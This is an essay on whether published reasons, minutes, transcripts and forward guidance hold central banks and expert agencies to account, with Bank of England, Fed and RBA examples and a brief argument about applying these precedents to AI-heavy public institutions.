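# Central banks and expert agencies as precedents for holding delegated power to account through published reasons

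## Delegated power and the duty to give reasons

Central banks and regulatory agencies make binding decisions under powers granted by a legislature. Voters do not elect the people who run them, and much of their work is too technical for most citizens to follow. In return for these powers, democracies commonly require them to publish reasons for their decisions. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over how much this duty achieves. The argument now also bears on AI, because a public body that relies on AI systems for analysis or decisions may be at least as hard for citizens to follow as a central bank.

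An interest-rate decision shows the problem clearly. On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, raised Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%. Bank Rate is the interest rate the Bank pays commercial banks and building societies on money they hold with it, and the rate it charges them on loans, so a change usually affects what those lenders charge their own customers. The Bank's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026), a page for the general public, explains how an increase is meant to lower inflation: more expensive loans leave people with less to spend, and businesses that sell less find it harder to raise prices.

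Borrowers bear much of the cost. If a lender passes on the whole quarter-point rise, a household with a £200,000 loan pays about £500 more interest a year. Grice (2026) reported in *Mortgage holders brace for 'painful rise' after interest rate hike* that around 2.3 million households will come off fixed-rate mortgages by the end of 2027. The average two-year fix stood at 5.87% at the start of November. Lenders price those fixes largely on what markets expect the Bank to do next, so both the rate and what the Bank says about future decisions affect these households.

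The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate by a quarter point to 4%. The dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted a rise to 4.25% because she feared "non-linear inflation risks", as Gulf Times reported in *BoE raises rates for first time since 2023, warns another move likely* (2026). According to Financial News' *Bank of England lifts Bank Rate to 4%* (2026), the committee saw limited evidence of "second-round effects", meaning higher wages and prices that people set in response to the energy shock, but judged that the risk of them had grown since September. Huw Pill thought a single quarter-point rise was unlikely to be enough. Alan Taylor called the rise insurance and thought the next move could go in any direction. To judge between these reasons, a borrower would need a view on how fast energy costs pass into wages and how much a quarter-point rise holds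 wages back. Few borrowers have one, and even the committee's members, who have a staff of economists, disagreed.

### Why legislatures delegate

Delegation is a legislature's grant of decision-making power to an unelected body. One reason for it is expertise, since members of parliament have neither the time nor the training to set interest rates eight times a year. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks commitment is a better reason, because a body that does not have to win the next election can stick to a widely supported aim that politicians would be tempted to drop. He pointed out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians, so he thinks expertise cannot be the whole case for delegation.

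Monetary policy is the standard example. A government facing an election can gain from cheap credit, because spending and jobs tend to rise before prices do. Workers and firms who expect this seek higher wages and set higher prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and little lasting gain in jobs. Economists call this inflationary bias. Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, compares the remedy to Ulysses at the mast, because governments needed a restraint on their own conduct after the inflation of the 1970s and independent central banks supplied one.

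A body can only commit to an aim that somebody has fixed, so one body usually chooses the aim and another chooses the means. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025) states that the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank "operational responsibility" for meeting the government's inflation target. The government sets the target, now 2%, and the MPC sets the interest rate. Mann and Taylor could argue over which rate would bring inflation back to 2%, but neither had the authority to aim for 3%.

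The distinction between setting aims and choosing means is less clear in practice. How quickly to bring inflation down is formally a question of means, but a faster return to target puts more of the cost on people with mortgages, and a slower one puts more of it on people whose wages lag behind prices. Central banks have also taken on much more since the 2008 financial crisis, and Lastra thinks this wider role brings them closer to the political agenda. Regulatory agencies often have several vague aims of equal rank, so when they choose the means they also decide much of the aim.

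In *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, Matthews (2019) writes that the democratic problem grows more acute as agencies make more policy choices with the force of law, as opposed to carrying out choices the legislature has made. This worry dates back to at least 1937, when a committee on administrative management warned President Roosevelt of a "headless 'fourth branch' of government".

### What accountability requires

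Since voters cannot dismiss these officials, someone else has to be able to call them to account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he gave it a narrow meaning that much later work has adopted. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor has to answer for some conduct. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not be the body that granted the power, since courts review agencies they did not appoint.

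The actor is formally or informally obliged to tell the forum what it did and to explain and justify it. The forum can then ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can pass judgement, for instance by approving an annual account or denouncing a policy. The actor may then face consequences, which range from fines and vetoes to a minister's resignation. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as having to answer in front of television cameras.

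In the Bank's case the MPC is the actor, and the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons is one of its forums. The MPs can read the minutes, call in MPC members, ask why they did not act sooner and publish a verdict, but they cannot reverse the rate rise. Bovens's account allows for this, because the consequences may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot stop it, but parliament can then press the minister, who presses the agency.

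Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility, even if nobody ever uses it, separates being held to account from merely providing information. A body that explained itself fully to a forum with no power to sanction it would count as accountable under the looser definition but not under Bovens's. Publication alone would meet most of the looser definition's requirements.

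He also distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation, which people often confuse with it. Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but does not guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it. Consultation gives people a say before a decision, whereas an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards.

Accountability in this sense is also narrower than democratic direction. Under democratic direction, elected representatives can set a body's aims, learn whether it pursues them, and change its aims, people or decisions. A court may hold an agency to account for ignoring evidence without bringing the agency any closer to what elected representatives want.

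### Reasons, data and causes

Published reasons belong to the step in which the actor explains and justifies its conduct. Reason-giving here means publishing the considerations a body offers to justify its decision. The MPC gave a reason when it argued that raising the rate now would limit how far energy costs spread into other prices. Critics can respond with reasons of their own, arguing that the spread is unlikely or that the harm to borrowers outweighs the benefit of limiting it.

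Publishing data gives critics less to answer than publishing reasons does. When the Office for National Statistics announces that consumer prices rose 3.5% in the year to September, readers could use the figure to argue for or against a rate rise, but the announcement itself contains no argument for them to answer.

A causal explanation identifies what led to a decision. If a historian discovered that several MPC members had voted for the rise because newspapers had mocked them as slow, that would explain the vote without justifying it.

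A committee may justify a decision with a sound argument that played no part in how its members reached it, and an accurate account of their motives may contain nothing that would persuade an opponent. How much this difference between justification and cause matters depends on what the forum reviewing the decision needs to know. A court that asks only whether a decision is defensible can work with the justification alone. A parliament that wants to know what the committee will do next also needs to know its members' motives, because they may well drop an argument they never relied on once it becomes inconvenient.

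### Reasons as part of democratic legitimacy

Most defences of the duty to give reasons treat it as a means to other ends. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law at Yale, sets out that view in *Reasoned Administration* (2007) before going beyond it. In his account, officials explain themselves to superiors, legislators and courts because those people can make life unpleasant for an official whose explanation fails. Citizens have no such power, but officials give them reasons too, partly to win cooperation and avoid lawsuits, and partly because legislators and judges insist on it. They do so because a person who has received reasons can spot an error and complain, which leaves legislators and judges with less monitoring to do.

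American courts have mostly taken this view. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court said officials should state their reasons to show that they had based their decisions on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and that the hearing had not been a charade.

Mashaw thinks this leaves out what matters most. Drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, he starts from the premise that rational beings act for reasons and need reasons to make sense of what they do. An authority that coerces people without giving reasons treats each of them as "a mere object of the law or political power". If that is right, people have a claim to reasons even when reasons don't make decisions more accurate or deter abuse. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the obligation to give reasons within a right to good administration, but Mashaw finds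 that lawyers in both Europe and the United States still treat it largely as a support for other rights.

He concludes that the most fundamental function of reason-giving is "the creation of authentic democratic governance". Mashaw (2018), in *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures. Congress can pass a statute simply because it has the votes, while an agency must explain its reasons for issuing a rule.

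This bold claim is hard to reconcile with Tucker's view that insulated power needs aims that come out of public debate in an elected legislature. It is also harder to apply to technical bodies. Reasons can be useful as a tool as long as a few overseers understand them, but they show respect to the person who lives under a decision only if that person can understand them too. A borrower who cannot follow an argument about second-round effects seems to have received less than Mashaw has in mind. A defender could reply that the borrower can at least find someone to check the argument, and that the Bank also publishes a plain version, but it is not obvious that either reply is enough.

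### The argument from precedent

Four forms of the duty to give reasons have a long enough record to study. Minutes are a committee's published record of what its members argued and how they voted. Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its likely future decisions or the conditions on which they depend, as when the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that November's rate rise was unlikely to be the last unless the conflict in the Middle East ended. Under notice and comment, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. A regulatory impact statement sets out a proposed rule's purpose, alternatives, costs and benefits.

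The argument from precedent starts from these practices and ends with AI. Call a public body AI-heavy if AI systems do much of its analysis, drafting or deciding. Most citizens will be unable to follow how such a body reaches its conclusions, but most citizens cannot follow the MPC either, and democracies have lived with that. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Central banks and regulatory agencies have stayed answerable while holding delegated power.
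2. Their published reasons did much of the work of keeping them answerable.
3. This held although most citizens did not understand the reasons.
4. AI-heavy institutions resemble these bodies in the respects that matter.

The argument's conclusion is that published reasons can keep AI-heavy institutions under democratic direction too. It depends on all four premises, and people dispute each one.

Some doubt that the older bodies have been so answerable. Tucker observes that citizens can vote out a government that fails but not their unelected governors, and a vague mandate leaves citizens no standard to judge them by. In the United States, the terms of control are in dispute. On 28 October 2026, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, voted 10–2 to leave them unchanged. Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*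 that one dissenter was Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom President Trump has tried to fire.

Even if central banks and expert agencies have stayed accountable, published reasons may not be the cause. Officials may behave because legislatures can rewrite their mandates and courts can strike down their rules, and the reasons may add little. Stiglitz writes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that most scholars and policymakers value reason-giving, that legal "realists" have long doubted it achieves much, and that researchers have done surprisingly little to test who is right. If the realists are right, an institution that relies heavily on AI could publish excellent reasons and still escape control.

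The dispute about public understanding is mostly about what can substitute for it. Legislative committees, courts, journalists, analysts and interest groups can check technical reasons on other people's behalf, but they do not all serve the same people. Yields on two-year British government bonds rose after the November decision, so traders were evidently paying attention. But they were protecting their own positions, and a household about to remortgage may have wanted different questions asked.

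The comparison with institutions that rely heavily on AI is also contested. An MPC member can explain her thinking to MPs and concede a point under questioning. When an AI system has done the analysis, the official who signs the reasons may not know what drove the result, so the stated reasons may differ more from the actual causes of the decision. However, officials have always signed work that others did for them, and few governors could reproduce their own bank's forecast by hand.

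## Minutes and transcripts as a record of how a decision was reached

Minutes and transcripts come closer than most published reasons to describing how officials reached a decision. They might therefore show whether a committee's stated reasons influenced its choice. But people who expect outsiders to read their words may speak differently, or decide before the meeting. Economists know a good deal about this because of a 1993 accident at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank.

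### Four kinds of record

A policy statement is the short text that a committee issues with its decision. It usually gives the majority's main argument and leaves out most of what members said against it. Minutes summarise the discussion at more length, so readers can see which arguments members considered. But someone writes the summary afterwards, and the members can tidy it. *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) reports that the Bank's committee members agree the text line by line.

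Attributed votes show who supported each decision. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* that only three MPC members had backed a quarter-point rise at the meeting before November's 8–1 vote. Because the Bank names the voters, an MP can ask each member who switched why they changed their mind.

Votes can also hide disagreement, especially on a committee that values unity. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) members made in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, 2026).

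A verbatim transcript records nearly everything members said in the meeting, including ideas they raised and then dropped. It omits what they said to each other outside the meeting, and the central banks that publish transcripts do so only after several years.

The three largest Western central banks combine these records differently:

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
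|---|---|---|---|
| With the decision | Short statement | Summary and full minutes | President's statement to the press |
| Votes by name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account of the discussion | Minutes some weeks later, mostly without names | Minutes the same day, with a statement from each member | Account some weeks later, without names |
| Transcript | Whole meeting, after five years | Decision meeting only, after eight years | None |

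The Bank of England publishes more on the day of a decision than the Fed or the European Central Bank (ECB). Its *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026) contains both the summary and the minutes of the November meeting, and Danske Bank noted in *Bank of England* (2026) that the members' individual statements revealed different views on what should happen next. The Fed publishes less at first, and Rugaber reported in *Warsh's gamble* (2026) that its statement shrank from 341 words to 132 after Kevin Warsh became chair in May 2026. It eventually publishes transcripts of whole meetings, which the other two banks do not. The ECB has published accounts of its meetings since 2015 but keeps the minutes themselves closed for 30 years.

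### The discovery of 1993

Fed staff had taped FOMC meetings since the mid-1970s to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy in the archives. Members believed that the tapes were erased and didn't generally know about the transcripts. Henry B. Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, and his committee held two hearings on the subject in the autumn of 1993. During a conference call on 15 October, as FOMC members prepared for the second hearing, most of them learned that the transcripts existed (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, 2017).

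Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, was evasive with the House committee at first. He argued that members tested ideas on each other, rejected many of them and changed their minds, and that they could not do this if their half-formed thoughts would soon become public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members could already foresee this by November 1993.

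A sudden change in what FOMC members expected gave researchers something close to an experiment. Until October 1993, members believed that outsiders would never read their exact words, but from November they expected outsiders to read all of them. The change came from a dispute with Congress and was unrelated to the quality of the FOMC's debates. Only a few members had known about the transcript archive beforehand.

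### Why publication might help or harm

Most theories about the effects of publishing minutes and transcripts start from career concerns, meaning that committee members want outsiders such as future employers, politicians and other economists to think they are good at their jobs. AI systems may not share this motive.

Career concerns can make committee members work harder, which economists call the discipline effect. A member who knows that other economists will read her remarks has more reason to study the data before she speaks.

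The same concerns can make members agree too readily, which is called the conformity effect. Competent people who study the same economy tend to reach the same view, so when two members disagree, an outsider can infer that at least one of them is wrong. A member who is unsure of her judgement is therefore safer agreeing with the others. Some models predict the opposite for members who know how able they are, because contradicting colleagues can make them look clever. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether publication improves decisions.

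### Less dissent in the room

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use the 1993 episode to test whether members became less willing to disagree once they knew that the Fed would publish transcripts. *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (2004), which they developed into a 2008 article, used members' comments on Greenspan's proposals as well as formal votes, because the votes were too uniform to reveal much. Voting members voiced 48 dissents in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 (about 15% of all the opinions they gave) and 27 in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997 (about 8%).

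The fall is large, but comparing two periods cannot show that the transcripts caused it. Warsh, who sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, pointed out that Greenspan's reputation was growing over the same years, which would also have made members reluctant to contradict him. Political scientists Gardner and Woolley add that moderates joined the committee and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement.

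Alternatively, members may have kept disagreeing somewhere else. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models this with a committee of three that must decide whether to change the interest rate. Some members are "smart" and always read the economy correctly, while the others are in effect guessing, and nobody knows who is which. Smart members always agree with each other, so open disagreement damages everyone's reputation.

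Suppose a rate change is justified only if all three members think it is. If they meet in secret and then change the rate, outsiders will conclude that all three agreed. Under the model's formulas, outsiders who had thought each member 50% likely to be smart would raise that estimate to 64% after a change and lower it to 46% if the rate stayed the same. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them think they should.

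Opening the debate to the public removes this temptation, because outsiders can then see the disagreement. But it also gives members a reason to meet privately first and agree on a position. If they all take part in this pre-meeting, they only act out the formal meeting, and the public learns no more than it did under secrecy. If only some take part, they settle their position with less information. Swank and colleagues conclude that publication combined with pre-meetings is typically worse for the public than a closed meeting, although it reveals something about where the members who met beforehand differ from the rest.

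Greenspan had predicted "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions" if Congress got what it wanted. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, later said that Greenspan visited governors before FOMC meetings to explain which way he was leaning. After a while Greenspan moved these talks to the governors' own meeting the day before, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take" than the FOMC meeting itself.

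The pattern of dissent fits this account. The FOMC consists of up to seven governors, who work in Washington alongside the chair, and the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks, who did not attend the governors' discussions. Dissents by governors fell from 17 to 5, while dissents by voting presidents fell only from 31 to 22. Members did not have less to argue about in the later years, since the FOMC changed its interest rate ten times in 1994–97 and five times in 1989–92. Still, nobody kept a record of the pre-meetings, and Meyer arrived too late to say whether they had become more common since 1993. Warsh recalls that members did not set out to avoid the transcripts, but that they talked about policy more or less continuously and some of those conversations inevitably happened in small groups.

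Gardner and Woolley doubt that the meetings became less deliberative. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when they reason, and counted the sentences containing them in every FOMC transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences was 14.3% before members knew about publication and 18.6% afterwards, but the rise began in August 1987, when Greenspan became chair. After controlling for the chair, the state of the economy and several other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect on this share, although members did speak more formally for a while.

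The study covers a much longer period than the work on dissent, and it makes a good case that the chair matters more than the transcripts. But it measures deliberation by counting reasoning words, and a member who reads out a carefully argued speech and ignores everyone else will use plenty of them. The count could therefore hold steady while real exchange declined.

### Comparing new and experienced members

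Hansen and colleagues found signs of such a decline. They compared how the 19 people who were on the FOMC in late 1993 spoke in the four years before and after. In the part of the meeting where members debate interest rates, each spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also cited 45% more numbers. This suggests that members gave longer, more scripted contributions and had less back-and-forth. However, the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, and if editors removed brief interruptions, that would exaggerate the drop.

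Other things were changing too, including the economy and fashions in monetary economics. To separate the effect of publication from these changes, Hansen and colleagues relied on the idea that career concerns should matter more to newcomers. Outsiders have already formed a view of someone who has spent 25 years in the Federal Reserve System, and one more transcript will not alter it much. If publication works through reputation, newcomers should change their behaviour more than veterans in the same meetings.

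They estimated this equation for each measure of how members spoke:

*y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η · Experience(i,t) + φ · Published(t) × Experience(i,t) + ε(i,t)*

Here *y* is, for example, the number of questions that member *i* asked in meeting *t*. The term *α* accounts for each member's habits, and *δ* accounts for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. *Experience* is the member's years in the Federal Reserve System, *Published* equals one from November 1993 and zero before, and *ε* is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The main coefficient, *φ*, measures how much the link between experience and behaviour changed once members expected publication.

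The results differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the first part, members take turns describing the economy, mostly from prepared notes. Newcomers' use of numbers there rose more than that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, by a margin equal to 48% of the pre-1993 average. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics. Both changes would be expected if they had prepared more.

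In the debate on interest rates that follows, the chair states his view and the others respond. Newcomers cut their statements by 34% more than veterans did, and their questions by 52% more. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, though this last effect was small, at 3.5%. So the newcomers seem to have prepared better and then conformed more. Hansen and colleagues found no such pattern when they reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, which makes it unlikely that the two groups were already diverging.

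To find out whether discipline or conformity was the stronger effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence much as a search engine ranks web pages. A member counts as influential if colleagues later take up the topics she raised, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. By this measure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues infer that newcomers were contributing more information than before, and therefore that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

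Warsh was not fully convinced, because in his experience new members settle in quickly and either get used to dissenting or do not. Hansen and colleagues checked this by leaving out each member's first few meetings, and most of their results held. A harder problem is that their method can only detect changes that differ with experience, so it would miss the effect if publication made every member equally cautious. Influence is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a committee can take up a newcomer's topic and still set the wrong interest rate.

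### Whether the recommendations got better

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of members' advice directly, using 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made in 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. As in the earlier studies, they found that members disagreed with the chair less often after 1993. The rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents.

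They then built a model in which the economy is either in a boom, when the right advice is "hawkish" (a higher interest rate), or in a recession, when it is "dovish" (a lower one). Each member sees an imperfect signal of the economy's state. Members differ in how accurate their signals are, how far they lean towards one kind of advice, and how much they care about seeming expert. Because the data cover periods with and without publication, they could use the model to separate a member's leanings from her concern for reputation. A member who prefers high interest rates will recommend them whether or not her advice is published, while one who cares about her reputation will change her advice when it is published.

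They used these estimates to calculate how often members would have given the right advice if the Fed had always published transcripts, and how often if it never had. In every part of the period, members would have been right more often overall with publication, mainly because they hid their biases. A habitual hawk who wants to pass for an unbiased expert has to recommend lower rates when the evidence points that way. This improved the advice by more than conformity harmed it, so a committee whose members disagree less may still give better advice.

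Publication did better than secrecy in recessions but worse in booms. The overall verdict in favour of publication depends on treating mistakes in recessions and booms as equally bad. Someone who worries mainly about inflation might reasonably prefer a closed meeting, because timid advice during a boom lets prices rise too fast, while someone who worries mainly about unemployment would prefer an open one.

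Publication also seemed to change whom members addressed. Once they expected outsiders to read the transcripts, regional presidents became more inclined to favour lower rates when unemployment in their region was above the national level, a link that was not clear before 1993. Voters in those regions may welcome this, but the FOMC sets one interest rate for the whole country. In the model, large regional differences led to more errors under publication. The ECB might have a similar problem if it named its speakers, since many of them run national central banks.

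These results depend heavily on the model, which reduces every decision to a choice between two options and correctly predicts about 70% of individual recommendations. Advice is "correct" if it suits the state of the economy that the model infers from forecasts and the members' own recommendations. Nobody checked the advice against later inflation and unemployment. The study is good evidence that less dissent need not mean worse advice, but weaker evidence of how much the advice improved.

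### The case for a private first day

The Bank of England faced the question of whether to publish transcripts two decades after the Fed did. In March 2014 it told the Treasury Committee that it recorded meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) and deleted the recordings once it had published the minutes. The MPs wanted transcripts. Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to review the matter. Warsh listened to recordings and interviewed everyone who had served on the MPC since 2007.

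MPC meetings then ran over two days. Warsh found that on the first day members tried to make sense of the data together, proposing explanations, testing them and dropping the ones that failed. On the second day each member explained how he or she would vote and why, often choosing evidence that supported that vote. Warsh called the first day "inquiry" and the second "advocacy", a distinction he borrowed from research on management.

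Warsh argued that inquiry makes a committee's decisions better than one person's, and that it depends on people being willing to say things that may turn out to be wrong. He thought that publishing such discussion, even years later, risked a "chilling effect". By the second day members have made up their minds, so a transcript can do less harm, and it may encourage them to prepare. He therefore recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, and that it neither record nor transcribe the first. Fuller minutes would describe the first day's main arguments instead. In an early version of their study, Hansen and colleagues had urged policymakers to look for arrangements that kept the discipline and reduced the conformity, and Warsh cited this as a motive for his proposals.

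The American evidence only partly supported Warsh. He relied a good deal on Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey of the London School of Economics (LSE), who had found that set-piece speeches became more common at the FOMC. She thought the transcripts had quite possibly contributed, but noted that the timing did not fit 1993 very well. Warsh also warned against assuming that the MPC would react as the FOMC had. MPC members have a stronger tradition of independence. They outvoted the governor nine times between 1997 and 2014, whereas neither Greenspan nor his successor, Ben Bernanke, ever voted in the minority.

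The Bank accepted most of this and kept the first day private. According to LSE's *Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, the Bank began transcribing the decision meeting in March 2015, for release with the staff briefings after eight years, and from August 2015 it published the minutes at the same time as the decision.

If, as Warsh describes, members change their minds on the first day and argue for settled positions on the second, the Bank transcribes the part of the meeting that reveals least about how they reached those positions. It has in effect made the pre-meeting official. That is probably better than leaving members to hold such talks informally, because all nine attend and the minutes have to give some account of what they discussed. But an MP who suspects that the committee dismissed an awkward argument on the first day can consult only those minutes, and the committee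 approves their wording.

Iaryczower and colleagues found that advice was better overall when the Fed published everything, which gives some reason to think Warsh was too cautious. But their model does not test his main worry, because each member in it receives a signal and makes a recommendation without learning from the others. If a private first day is valuable because members learn from each other, the model would not capture that value.

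### What a record can prove

A transcript records what a member argued at a meeting, which makes it hard for her to claim later that she said something else. With enough transcripts, researchers can also check whether members' votes followed from the concerns they expressed. Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) did this in *Narratives under the microscope*, using AI language models to extract each MPC member's views from the Bank's transcripts for 2015 to 2017. Members who voiced more concern about inflation or stronger growth were more likely to vote for higher rates, but only their views on growth helped to explain votes for a cut.

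This is useful evidence that the stated reasons were connected to the votes. If the committee had talked constantly about inflation and then voted without regard to it, the analysis would have shown that. But a member who had made up her mind on other grounds would presumably have picked arguments to match her vote, and the analysis would have produced the same result. A transcript also can't rule out that the decisive conversation took place elsewhere.

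The FOMC transcripts from before November 1993 are the best evidence of how such a committee argues in private, because the speakers did not expect outsiders to read their words. A central bank could produce more transcripts like these only by misleading its own members about whether outsiders would read them. Committee members have since known that their published records would be read by outsiders, so those records show which reasons they were willing to defend in public.

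That may be enough for a parliament, provided the reasons are published in time. The MPC's minutes are, but the Bank publishes the transcripts only eight years after the meeting. The MPC's four external members can serve at most two three-year terms, so they will normally have left by then.

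## Forward guidance as a public test of later decisions

Forward guidance is a central bank's statement of what it is likely to do later. Anyone can check it against the decisions the bank makes over the following months or years. Outsiders have few ways to check minutes, which give the bank's account of a decision it has already made. But a bank that expects to be checked against its guidance may stick to it after it should have changed course.

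Central banks adopted forward guidance mainly for economic reasons. Long-term interest rates depend largely on what lenders expect short-term rates to be over the coming years. In the 2010s short-term rates were close to zero and could hardly fall further. As the Kent Clark Center's *The Fed’s New Approach* explains, a strong signal that short-term rates would stay there helped bring long-term rates down.

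### Forecasts and promises

Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago distinguished two kinds of guidance in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). In "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, a central bank forecasts the economy and what it will probably do in response. In "Odyssean" guidance, it commits itself to a future action, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Andrew Bailey gave Delphic guidance when he warned that November's rate rise was unlikely to be the last, but it would have been Odyssean if he had promised another rise whatever happened.

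The two kinds can push the economy in opposite directions. If a bank forecasts two years of low rates, people may conclude that it expects a weak economy, and spend less. If it promises to keep rates low even after a recovery has begun, they have a reason to borrow and spend more. Campbell and colleagues examined how private forecasters reacted when FOMC announcements changed the interest rates that markets expected. When expected rates rose, forecasters expected less unemployment, although higher rates should have made them expect more. They apparently took the announcements as good news about the economy.

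Outsiders also need to ask different questions about a failed forecast and a broken promise. When a bank departs from a forecast, a parliament will want to know whether the economy changed or the bank changed its approach to policy. A changed economy is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise, because the bank made the promise knowing that it would later be tempted to break it. Once a recovery begins, the bank will want to raise rates early to restrain inflation, and the main thing stopping it is fear for its reputation. So a promise of low rates works only if breaking it would hurt the bank, and the prospect of that harm also makes it harder for the bank to correct a mistake.

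### Checking decisions against a reaction function

A reaction function is the rule that links economic conditions to a central bank's decisions. Suppose that a bank with a 2% inflation target has behaved for years as if it followed this formula, with every figure in per cent:

*interest rate = 3 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2) − (unemployment − 5)*

A hypothetical central bank has set its rate at 3%, plus 1.5 points for each point of inflation above its 2% target, minus one point for each point of unemployment above 5%. With inflation at 3% and unemployment at 5%, the rate is 4.5%. Inflation then rises to 4% and unemployment to 5.5%. The formula gives 3 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.5%, but the bank sets a rate of 4.75%. This doesn't prove the bank is wrong, but an outsider can ask why the rate is 0.75 points lower than its past behaviour would suggest.

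Suppose the bank replies that half a point of inflation comes from a temporary jump in energy prices, which it has decided to ignore. With inflation at 3.5%, the formula gives 4.75%, so the reason accounts for the whole gap. Outsiders can also check the reason later in two ways. Inflation should fall by about half a point once energy prices settle. If energy prices fall sharply, the bank should ignore that as well. If it cuts rates in response, a member of parliament can ask why it ignores energy prices only when they are rising.

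If the bank gives no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a new forecast, has become more tolerant of inflation or has given in to a minister who wants cheap credit.

Central banks do not bind themselves to a formula, so outsiders have to estimate one from past decisions. That formula can shift as committee members change. A bank can make it easier to estimate by stating in advance which conditions would lead it to act.

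### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

The Bank of England gave forward guidance on 7 August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor. Its Monetary Policy Committee said it did not intend to raise Bank Rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. The committee's forecasts implied that this would take about three years.

The MPC stressed that it would reconsider the rate at 7% and would not automatically raise it. It also listed three developments that would cancel the guidance:

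- the MPC judged that inflation in 18 to 24 months' time was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher;
- people's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer in line with the target;
- the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators could not contain.

One member, Martin Weale, voted against the guidance because he wanted the inflation test to look less far ahead.

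Unemployment fell below 7% in the three months to February 2014, about half a year after the guidance began. The economy had grown faster than the Bank expected while output per worker barely improved, so employers had hired more people. That February the MPC replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance. Before raising rates, it wanted the economy to use up more of its spare capacity, which it put at 1–1.5% of GDP, and it expected any rises to be gradual. Statisticians publish the unemployment rate, but nobody can observe spare capacity directly, so outsiders had to rely much more on the Bank's own estimates.

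In June 2014 Carney said the first rate rise could come sooner than markets expected, and less than two weeks later he sounded more cautious before the Treasury Committee. Pat McFadden, a Labour MP on that committee, compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The Bank cut rates in 2016 and did not raise them until November 2017.

The threshold helped MPs hold the Bank to account. Anyone could look up the unemployment rate and see that the forecast was wrong by more than two years, and MPs pressed Carney on what he would do next. But unemployment turned out to be a poor guide to whether the economy needed higher interest rates, and the MPC itself judged whether the inflation condition had been met.

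There is little sign that the guidance delayed a rate rise the economy needed. Inflation fell from 2.8% in July 2013 to 0.5% in December 2014, which gave the MPC good reason to wait. The MPC had also left itself free to raise rates or hold them when unemployment reached 7%.

### Australia's expectation of no rise until 2024

The Reserve Bank of Australia's (RBA) guidance included both a condition and a date. In November 2020 the RBA cut its main interest rate to 0.1% and said it would not raise it until actual inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2–3%. It said it did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years, and from February 2021 it said "2024 at the earliest". It was also prepared to buy government bonds to keep the interest rate on three-year bonds at about 0.1%, which made the date look firmer.

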